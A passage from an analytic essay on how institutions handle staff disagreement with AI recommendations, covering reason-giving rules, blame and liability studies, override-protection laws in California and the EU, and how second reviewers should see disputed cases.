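One reason to ask more of people who reject a recommendation is that the model may be right more often than they are when the two disagree. In the earlier example of a 95 percent accurate model, staff are wrong in about two out of three disagreements. Writing down a reason may make them notice that they don't have one. It also gives a reviewer something to check and helps the institution work out what to repair, whereas the institution rarely learns anything new from an acceptance.

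Another argument is fairness. If Avola applies the law correctly, a caseworker who departs from it without a good reason treats one claimant differently from another. The Polish government made a similar complaint about the old system, which it thought gave clerks too much room for arbitrary choices.

An institution that tells the public "staff decide" is promising that somebody has judged each case. If staff can accept a recommendation without giving a reason, they can accept it without judging the case, and nobody can tell afterwards. Reasons for rejections also can't reveal the errors that staff and the model share, because staff accept those recommendations. And some good objections are hard to put into words. A nurse, for example, may see that a patient looks worse but not yet be able to say why.

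Medical ethicists debate the "rule of disagreement", which requires extra work only when a doctor and an AI disagree. One objection is that the doctor owes the patient a justification for the diagnosis either way, and that an AI's agreement provides one only to the extent that the AI is accurate and independent of the doctor.

The accuracy argument is good where an institution has measured staff performance and found that overrides usually make things worse. It is much weaker where nobody has checked, as in the city that did not track Avola's errors. It also doesn't justify asking staff for reasons they cannot give, such as an explanation of where a hidden formula went wrong.

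In deciding when to require a reason, the possible harm often matters more than whether the person disagreed with the model. Detaining someone, stopping a payment or giving fluids to a dialysis patient needs a reason whether a person or a model proposed it. Under that rule, an immigration official would explain why she accepted a recommendation to take enforcement action, but might need only a word or two to reject it. Child welfare screening in Allegheny County is more difficult because a needless investigation and a missed case of abuse can both do serious harm, so it makes sense to ask for a short reason whether or not the decision is to investigate.

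### Making the two choices cost the same

The simplest remedy is to require a written reason for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. In the example of 10,000 cases, staff agree with the model in 8,600 and disagree in 1,400. If they reject every recommendation they disagree with and each reason takes two minutes to write, explaining the rejections takes about 47 hours and explaining the acceptances another 287. Staff who have to explain thousands of routine acceptances will probably start pasting in the same sentence. Institutions should therefore keep this requirement for decisions that can do serious harm, where staff have fewer reasons to write and someone might read them.

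A remedy that takes less time is to ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. Explaining 5 percent of the 8,600 would take about 14 hours. If staff and the model make independent errors, only 50 of those acceptances are wrong, and the sample would include two or three of them. Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from people taking more care because they might have to explain any case. The software has to choose the sample after the official commits to a decision, because if she knows in advance which cases she must explain, she can be careful with those and hurry through the others.

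In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that participants showed less automation bias when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, which suggests that people take more care under these conditions. What an employer holds people accountable for therefore matters. An official has a reason to look at the case if she expects to be asked whether she was right, but expecting to be asked why she differed from the model gives her a reason to agree with it.

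Sampling still leaves an imbalance. With a two-minute form and a 5 percent sample, an acceptance costs an average of six seconds and a rejection costs two minutes. An institution could close most of that gap by replacing the explanation for ordinary rejections with a short list of codes, such as:

- an entry in the record is wrong;
- a relevant fact is missing from the record;
- the recommendation contradicts itself or another result;
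- something else, or not sure.

Choosing a code takes a few seconds, and codes are easy to count. The first three refer to something another person can check. Hospitals already use lists like this for drug alerts, but they often include reasons such as "benefit outweighs risk", which a doctor can select for almost any patient. People in a hurry tend to choose the top option, so the software should vary the order. It should also leave room for an optional sentence.

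Staff can also enter a code when they accept a recommendation, such as "checked the record" or "relied on the recommendation". They will use the second code honestly only if their manager doesn't punish them for it. Relying on the recommendation may be fine in routine cases, but a benefits office that finds this code on most of its refusals has learned that staff aren't checking the record for most of them.

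## Who is blamed and who is protected

Staff also have to think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. If a nurse gives fluids because an alert and a protocol call for them, and the patient dies, she can cite both in her defence. If she withholds the fluids and the patient dies of sepsis, she has to explain why she trusted her own judgement over the hospital's system. She might think the two outcomes equally likely and equally bad, and still give the fluids because she would be blamed less if the patient died.

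It is hard to tell how often people follow a recommendation to avoid blame, because they act the same way as people who believe it. Some of the best evidence comes from Kentucky, where bail judges already had an algorithm's prediction when the state added a recommendation.

### A recommendation that added no information

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer described each case to a judge by telephone, and the judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) from a points checklist. In June 2011, a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The checklist did not change, and high-risk defendants got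 no recommendation. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

After this recommendation was introduced, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. The risk level was already available, which suggests that recommendations affect decisions through more than the information in them.

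Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, those just below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Part of that gap came from the word "moderate" and a difference in past felony convictions, but both existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. She attributes the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 percent relative to the 16 percent of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail.

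The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the other 20 percent, she puts the effect of the recommendation at 30 to 40 percent for cases near the cutoff. She also checked people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all, because judges can easily see that they are low-risk without a label. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 points. The same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so she excluded those offences.

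Her explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less costly to the judge. In her model, a judge requires money bail if

P(m) × c(m) > P(d) × c(d).

Here P(m) is the chance that the defendant commits misconduct after release without money bail, and c(m) is the criticism the judge would face if he did. P(d) is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and c(d) is the downside for the judge of jailing him. The recommendation changes neither probability, but it lowers c(m) because the judge can say she followed the state's advice.

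For example, suppose P(d) is one half, c(d) is 1 and c(m) is 4. The judge then requires money bail when the chance of misconduct is above 12.5 percent. If the recommendation lowers c(m) to 3, the threshold rises to 16.7 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent chance of misconduct is now released without money bail, even though nobody's estimate of his risk has changed.

Albright's results are stronger evidence against the information-only theory than for blame as the explanation. Judges may have respected the legislature's view of how many people to release, or started from the suggested answer and not moved far from it. Disagreeing also required them to give a reason, though a very short one. Her evidence about blame is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York City said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A state law also probably protects a judge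 from blame more than a software company's score would protect a nurse.

After the law took effect, judges still required money or ordered detention in roughly half of the cases where the state recommended otherwise.

This kind of protection from blame can improve decisions. Judges had a reason to be too harsh because only mistaken releases are discovered, and the recommendation offset some of that incentive. A sepsis protocol similarly protects a nurse from blame for giving fluids to a dialysis patient, whom the fluids may harm.

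### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI

Most malpractice suits settle privately or take years, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in invented ones. In an experiment from 2025 by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues, 1,334 people read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. The researchers varied what the participants learned about an AI system. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

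| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist clearly fared worse with jurors after disagreeing with a correct AI. Agreeing with a mistaken AI made no clear difference unless jurors also knew that its all-clears were very rarely wrong. Without that information, "the machine missed it too" may be a weaker defence than staff expect.

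In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggested that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". That could explain why telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. But jurors also had a sensible reason to be harsher when the AI had flagged the bleed. The radiologist had been warned and still missed it, and even a flag that is false half the time is a strong reason to look again.

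These percentages roughly show how the penalty could change a radiologist's decisions. Suppose that without AI she calls a scan clear if she thinks the chance of a bleed is below 2 percent. Once the AI flags the scan, missing a bleed is about 1.3 times as likely to lose her the case. To keep her legal risk the same, she would have to lower her threshold to about 1.5 percent and order more tests for patients between 1.5 and 2 percent. Baird told Penn State, in *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, that the penalty for disagreeing with AI is too high, and that patients then experience anxiety and unnecessary follow-up.

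In every version of the case, the radiologist had missed something, and in none was a radiologist sued for accepting a false alarm. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of pressure to accept an AI's alarms than of pressure to accept whatever it recommends.

In 2026 Bernstein and colleagues tested whether a different workflow would reduce the penalty. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that made the bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. The radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag in one version, and both before and after seeing it in the other. The abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (75 percent) sided with the patient after the single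 reading, and 74 of 140 (53 percent) after the double reading. That 53 percent is close to the 56 percent in the earlier experiment when the radiologist used no AI, so reading the scan before seeing the flag seems to have removed most of the penalty.

The jurors may have valued an opinion formed without the AI, or just a second look. We can't tell which, because the study had no version in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the flag. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so a hospital could adopt double reading, lower its legal risk and still miss as many bleeds. The better reason to read first is still that it makes disagreements easy to detect. Bernstein acknowledged to AJMC, in *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), that a second reading takes more time and said each practice would have to weigh that for itself.

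### Having the guideline on your side

A doctor's legal position also depends on whether the AI recommended standard care. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described an ovarian cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The participants included German doctors, whose ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US courts usually leave the question to a jury.

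These are the average ratings, grouped by the dose the patient received:

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

When doctors gave the same dose, the AI's support added about 0.4 points among US adults, whichever dose it was. Among German doctors, it added about 0.8 points for the nonstandard dose, while the difference for the standard dose could be chance. German adults showed a clear difference only for the standard dose. The US findings match those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), which reports an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer ran in March 2020.

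A doctor who rejects an AI's nonstandard advice and gives standard care seems to risk little, since participants rated her about as highly as one who accepted the advice. Rejecting the AI's advice is riskier when it matches the guideline, as in Henderson, where Hart's decision conflicted with both the alert and the protocol. But even the lowest average ratings were above the scale's midpoint, so the typical participant did not think overriding the AI was unreasonable in itself.

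### California's attempt to protect overrides

An employer can punish a nurse long before anyone sues. Assembly Member Liz Ortega told Capitol Weekly that health workers were in "a double bind" because they got blamed if they followed a mistaken AI and risked retaliation if they overrode it. She introduced a bill in February 2026 to deal with both problems.

The California Legislature's *AB 2575* (2026), as amended in June, would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," an AI system's output. It would have applied to workers who were providing direct patient care and using professional judgement within their scope of practice, and they could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. Because the bill covered reliance, an employer could not have punished a nurse merely for following the system it gave her.

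AB 2575 would also have stopped the companies that develop these systems, and the hospitals that choose and deploy them, from arguing in court that a worker's failure to override the system was a superseding cause of the harm. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between an earlier party's conduct and the harm, so that the earlier party is no longer liable. Developers and hospitals could still have argued that the worker shared the fault. A jury might, for example, have assigned 60 percent of the fault to the developer, 25 percent to the hospital and 15 percent to the nurse.

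An earlier version would have required employers to tell workers in writing that they could override the system. The June amendments dropped that notice and left a statement of state policy that workers should be free to use their professional judgement. Workers could still ask for a list of the AI systems in use and information about each system's known risks and validation.

The legislature passed AB 2575, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He objected that the Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards beyond that office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). He did not discuss the clause on superseding causes in his veto message. On the same day he signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when such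 systems inform care. California clinicians therefore have a law that supports their judgement, but not the specific protection against retaliation that AB 2575 would have added. Unions still won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, according to Johnson's *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (2026).

### The case against protecting overrides

Hospitals, doctors' groups, health plans and life-science companies jointly opposed AB 2575. In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), they argued that the bill would let workers override a system without review or supervision and ignore information that could save a patient's life. They also argued that a hospital could become liable for responding to a bad override with discipline or peer review, in which clinicians examine a colleague's work. They said the disclosure rules would burden hospitals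 with forms designed for modern AI even for much older software, and small hospitals would struggle most with the fixed costs.

The worry about peer review is the most serious of these. If hospitals were afraid to examine overrides, they could not find out which ones had harmed patients, and overrides can make decisions worse, as they did for the bail judges who did worse than their algorithm. But the June text did not go as far as the coalition suggested. It protected workers from retaliation based "solely" on an override, and it kept their duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could presumably still have disciplined a nurse for withholding a treatment that any competent nurse would have given.

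It would have been hard to tell whether a hospital had punished a nurse for poor care or for disagreeing with the software. A hospital that fires a nurse after an override will normally cite poor care, and she will say the disagreement was the reason. Somebody then has to decide whether her judgement was clinically reasonable, and Newsom did not want to give the Labor Commissioner that decision. A clinical board could advise the Commissioner. A hospital could also make its own position easier to defend by reviewing harmful acceptances of the AI's recommendations in the same way as harmful overrides, since it could then show that it punishes poor care whether or not the worker agreed with the AI.

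The liability clause raises a different issue for the developer. A company that sells a sepsis alert may have priced and tested it assuming that a nurse would check each alert. If the nurse doesn't, the company can reasonably say that the hospital misused the product. But the company knows that people miss errors when they rely on software, so it should not be allowed to design the product around a perfectly attentive nurse. Letting juries divide the fault seems fair, and the June text allowed it.

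The Right to Override Act, a bill in Congress, would give health workers a federal right to override AI. It would have to address the same difficulty of separating protected disagreement from poor care.

### Two European approaches

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can decide not to use them, or can "disregard, override or reverse" their output. High-risk systems include many used in welfare, credit, hiring and the courts. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

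These rules ensure that somebody can override the system's recommendation, but they do not specifically protect that person from punishment for doing so. A benefits officer could have the training, authority and means to reject recommendations, and still get a poor appraisal for rejecting too many.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments move that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

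The EU's Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to a much smaller group. It covers companies, such as ride-hailing and food-delivery apps, that use software to assign work and monitor workers. Each company must have enough staff to oversee these systems, and those staff must have the authority to override automated decisions. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing that job. So an employee who refuses to confirm the software's proposal to suspend a courier would have some protection if her manager objected. The courier has a separate right to ask for a human review.

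EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive protects people whose assigned job is oversight, which avoids some of the Californian difficulty because disagreeing with the system is clearly part of their work. A nurse or benefits officer who encounters a recommendation while doing other work is not covered.

### Whether a right to override changes behaviour

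None of these laws has been in force long enough to show whether legal protection makes staff more willing to disagree. Other evidence suggests that permission alone does little to limit a recommendation's influence. The Polish job-centre clerks were allowed to override their software but seldom did. Kentucky's judges were free to ignore the recommendation and often did, but it still changed many of their decisions.

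A ban on retaliation might do more than permission to disagree, because retaliation is a risk that staff actually face. But the ban restrains only the employer, so it would not stop a jury from holding the AI's flag against a radiologist, or voters from turning against a judge. It is also hard to enforce against a manager who gives someone worse shifts or a lukewarm reference. To use the protection, a nurse needs a record of what she knew at the time and why she disagreed, so a short reason code can help her as well as the hospital.

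Protection could also encourage the wrong overrides. In the earlier example, where the model is 95 percent accurate and staff are 90 percent accurate, the model is wrong in only 32 percent of disagreements. Suppose a new law leads staff to act on 100 typical disagreements that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If they override the model every time, they correct about 32 errors and create about 68. If they dispute the recommendations instead, a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time corrects about 26 errors and creates about 14.

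There is good reason to protect disputes more strongly than overrides. A nurse who asks for a second look at an order for fluids has not yet changed anyone's treatment, so her employer has little reason to punish her even if she is wrong. A labour official could enforce that protection without judging the medicine, because the only question would be whether the hospital punished her for asking. Overrides would still need protection when there is no time to ask, and the official would need clinical advice in those cases.

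## What the second reviewer sees

When a nurse disputes an AI system's recommendation, the hospital has to decide what to show the second reviewer. The file could include the raw evidence, the AI's output, an explanation of that output, the nurse's reasons for objecting, and the names and job titles of everyone involved. The reviewer needs the evidence. Without it, she can only choose whom to believe, as would a reviewer at an online platform who wasn't shown the disputed post. The rest of the file might help her, but it might also bias her towards a wrong answer.

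### Knowing whether the first opinion came from an AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested whether second readers do better if they know whether an AI or a radiologist read a mammogram first. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists each acted as second reader for all 220. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reading came from an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. The second reader, whose decision was final, always saw the first reader's marks as plain boxes on the image and could accept them, dismiss them or add others.

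| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone: sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader alone: specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision: sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final decision: specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final decision: accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first. Yet when Sossavi and colleagues controlled for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading. Both results can be true because the AI made more mistakes. Working alone, it would make about 260 errors in 1,000 readings, compared with 155 for the radiologists. If second readers fixed half of the AI's errors and a fifth of the radiologists', 130 of the AI's errors and 124 of the radiologists' would remain.

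The researchers take the doubled odds as a sign that second readers scrutinised the AI more closely. But in half the cases the second readers had not been told who read first, and the AI's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63 percent of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 percent of those on benign masses.

The random disclosure is a better test of whether knowing the source matters. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 13.6 percent of readings when they didn't know the source and 19.1 percent when they did. These appear to be percentages of all readings, not of the first readers' errors, because they match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each. According to the paper's abstract, the increase came from learning that the first reader was an AI, but the results section combines AI and human first readers. Perhaps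 knowing the source helps because a reviewer can look for that source's usual mistakes. The second readers had all received a page on the AI's performance and common failures.

Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI findings of cancer, but no correct findings by radiologists. They made seven of the 13 dismissals when they knew the source and six when they didn't, so prejudice against AI probably isn't the main explanation. Most of the lesions were small or faint, and someone who has just rejected several false boxes may reject a true one too quickly. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining patients for Barrett's oesophagus also disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases.

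The study was small and took place at one centre, and one of the researchers is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI. The mammograms included far more cancers than a screening programme would see, which may have made the readers more vigilant, and the readers had no earlier images for comparison. After adjusting for the usual rarity of cancer, the researchers estimate that readers would recall 168 women per 1,000 for further tests if a radiologist read first and 208 if the AI did. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that readers in a real programme of 99,013 mammograms recalled about 36 per 1,000. The comparison between readers who knew the source and those who didn't is more trustworthy than the recall rates, because readers were assigned to the two groups at random. An AI set to produce fewer false marks might have done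 better as first reader.

Sossavi and colleagues showed every second reader the first opinion, so we can't tell from their study whether the readers would have done better without seeing it.

### Hiding the first opinion

Larger studies of breast screening suggest that second readers are more likely to agree with the first reader when they can see that reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* used data on 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where only some second readers could see the first decision. When the first reader had recalled a woman, the second was more likely to recall her too if the decision was visible. The odds of recall were about 8 percent lower when the decision was hidden, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. This was a cohort study, so other differences between the two groups of readings may explain part of the result. If second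 readers do copy the first, though, some errors would never reach arbitration.

A blinded second reader can still make mistakes. In the programme with 99,013 mammograms, blinded second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. The other 530 had further tests but did not have cancer.

### The fingerprint that matched the wrong man

Forensic laboratories have thought harder than most institutions about what to hide from a reviewer, partly because of the case of Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. The Spanish police sent the FBI photographs of a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found near the site. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, the FBI's computer returned 20 people whose prints shared features with it. Three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all identified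 the print as Mayfield's. The FBI held him for 14 days, until the Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) lists several causes of the misidentification. Mayfield's print was unusually similar to Daoud's. The examiners accepted weak explanations for the differences they saw, and the FBI did not re-examine the match when the Spanish police rejected it in April. The Inspector General also cited circular reasoning. The computer had only suggested Mayfield as a candidate, but after seeing his clear print, the original examiner went back to the poor-quality print from the bag and changed his analysis of it to include features he had seen in Mayfield's.

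The examiners who checked the match knew that a colleague had already made it, and they worked in a laboratory where disagreement was not expected. But the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to conclude that the checking procedure contributed to the error. The Mayfield case therefore supports having examiners record their analysis before they see the suggested answer more strongly than it supports hiding a colleague's conclusion from them.

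The Mayfield case also shows how irrelevant facts can affect a review. Mayfield had converted to Islam, and according to Fox News' *Report No Patriot Act Abuse in FBI Madrid Bomb Probe*, the Inspector General concluded that his religion probably made the examiners less willing to reconsider the match.

FBI examiners must now analyse a crime-scene print and mark its features on a photograph before they look at any suspect's print. If they notice something new during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph, so the original analysis stays intact. For the riskiest conclusions, such as a case that rests on a single matched print, the laboratory also uses blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's conclusion. A supervisor chooses the second examiner from a different team. That examiner gets unmarked photographs, because screen images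 would reveal the computer's match.

A blind verifier who received only matches could guess the first examiner's conclusion. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended in 2006 that the FBI mix in decoys, but the laboratory found decoys too time-consuming to make. Instead, the laboratory also sends blind verifiers some real cases in which the first examiner ruled the suspect out or couldn't decide. Examiners said in interviews that they couldn't guess the earlier conclusion.

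An FBI study of fingerprint examiners supports this kind of checking. When a different participant independently examined the same prints, the second examination detected every false match and most of the wrong exclusions. The study tested key decisions rather than the whole process, and the laboratory chose the prints, so results in ordinary casework could be worse.

### Why the reviewer should usually judge first

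The value of a second opinion depends on its independence. In the earlier example, the 95 percent accurate model is right in 950 of 1,400 disagreements, and a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time makes 280 mistakes. If she sees the AI's answer first and adopts it without further thought in a quarter of the cases, she makes about 320 mistakes and corrects 270 of the model's errors instead of 360. If she adopts the objector's answer that often instead, she makes about 450 mistakes. It therefore makes sense to hide both opinions from her at first, even if the main worry is deference to the AI.

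Being drawn towards the AI's answer can help if the AI is much better than the reviewer. With the 99 percent accurate model, the same reviewer makes 216 mistakes in 1,080 disagreements when judging on her own, and about 185 if she adopts the AI's answer in a quarter of those disagreements. The trial by Everett and colleagues may be an example. But this reviewer makes more mistakes than that model, so she shouldn't be settling disputes with it.

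Hiding the objector's opinion is hard because her reasons may include evidence. The reviewer needs to know a fact like "She has a dialysis catheter" but can see a conclusion like "the fluids are a mistake" later. A form could have separate boxes for facts and conclusions. The reviewer may still guess what the objector thinks from the facts she chose to add, but withholding the fact about the catheter would be much worse.

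The AI's opinion can also affect the evidence. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, doctors treated simulated patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. Most gave those patients more doses and later judged the drug more effective for them. A reviewer who read only "responded well to treatment" would be relying on a judgement that the wrong classification had influenced. She should see which entries people made after the recommendation, and get the original measurements where possible.

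### Whether explanations inform or persuade

A useful explanation helps a reviewer accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. If it only persuades, she accepts more of both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge an AI's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants could not easily check them. Each person saw one of five formats:

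| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated this argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. People accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues call the full reasoning persuasive but not informative, yet it helped people accept right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Each format was tested on 25 people who each saw four wrong answers, or 100 chances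 to accept a wrong answer. Arguing both sides appeared to prevent about seven of these mistakes, a difference that could be chance.

Larger studies also find that explanations make people follow the AI more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes with an AI's help. Written explanations made participants rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI with explanations reduced their accuracy by 9.1 points. The explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

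Even showing people whether an AI's parts agree can mislead them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed a car's photographs and specifications separately, then combined the results. The researchers chose cars so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

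There is also evidence that explanations can help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, explanations raised people's final accuracy in interpreting radiology reports from 76.4 to 88.9 percent when the AI was right and they would otherwise have started with a wrong answer. The effect may also depend on experience with AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI was wrong, text explanations misled people without AI experience 73.3 percent of the time and experienced users 36.9 percent of the time. Bar charts misled the experienced users more often than text did.

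An explanation that makes people follow the AI more can improve their everyday decisions, because the AI is usually right. The same explanation is riskier in a dispute, where the AI is wrong much more often.

Explanations can also take the place of reading the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with the source documents one click away. Of those who got no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who got a written one. The explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong verdicts, perhaps because most participants still read at least some of the evidence.

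Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to choosing which explanations to show them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 participants preferred reasoning that came with a plan or a list of subproblems, but they were better at finding planted errors in simpler step-by-step reasoning. They also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often when it came in the formats they preferred.

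### An order for showing the file

Together, these results support showing the file in three stages:

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The evidence without AI marks, plus any facts the objector has added | Her own answer and how confident she is |
| 2 | Both opinions, which one came from the AI, and the AI's error rates and known weaknesses | Whether she changes her answer, and what evidence changed it |
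| 3 | If she is still unsure, arguments for and against the AI's answer, with links to the evidence | Her final answer, with the earlier ones kept |

Stage 1 has the best support, from breast screening and from Mayfield's case, though applying it to staff disputes about AI is an inference. Separating the objector's facts from her conclusion is also an inference. The case for naming the AI in stage 2 rests mainly on Sossavi and colleagues, whose readers learned the source before making their own judgement. Leaving out the objector's rank is another inference, based on the risk that a reviewer will defer to a consultant or discount a junior nurse. Saving explanations for last follows from the evidence that they persuade people and lead them to read less, but the case for arguing both sides is tentative. None of these studies tested the whole sequence.

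The reviewer will also know that somebody objected if her queue contains only disputes. An institution can avoid this by mixing in undisputed cases, much as the FBI includes exclusions. If it already reviews a random sample, it can use those cases.

In an emergency, stage 1 can be a single question. A doctor in Henderson could have looked at the woman, her blood pressure and her catheter, and said what treatment she needed before anyone mentioned the alert or Hart's objection.

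## Who settles the dispute

After a reviewer has studied the file, the hospital still has to decide whose answer to accept. It could follow the AI every time, leave the decision to the doctor responsible for the patient, or bring in a second doctor. Medical ethicists have defended each rule, and breast screening researchers have tried the last one on thousands of mammograms.

### Following the AI

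The argument for following the AI starts from the reason doctors defer to specialists. A general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret a brain scan should adopt the opinion of an expert in reading such scans, because the expert knows more and is right more often. Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that if an AI system outperforms the expert in the same ways, the expert should follow the AI for the same reason. Doctors then have a duty to align their verdicts with the AI's, unless something else outweighs that duty.

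Bjerring and Busch assumed that future systems would be more accurate, more reliable and better informed than the best doctors. Greater accuracy is no longer far-fetched for some tasks. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored higher than doctors working without it. It is harder to assume that the AI is better informed, because the record may leave out something like Hart's catheter.

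Bjerring and Busch also think this duty conflicts with patient-centred medicine, which asks doctor and patient to share what they know and deliberate together. That is difficult if the doctor can't explain why the AI recommends a treatment. They don't resolve the conflict.

A milder argument for deferring to the AI doesn't assume that it is superior. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, discuss a case from Grote and Berens in which a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses with similar confidence. Grote and Berens thought deferring would seem reasonable because the algorithm had probably learned from several experts, but recognised that a doctor who doesn't know how the algorithm reached its answer will struggle to decide how much weight to give that answer. Learning from several experts also preserves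 the mistakes they share, though it may remove the quirks of any one of them.

### Leaving it to the responsible person

Most official guidance gives the final decision to a person. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles, for example, recommend that, with few exceptions, a human should be able to override a model used in medical decisions. Medical students seem to agree. In the survey *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5 percent of participants agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm's, while 8.4 percent agreed that the algorithm's should prevail.

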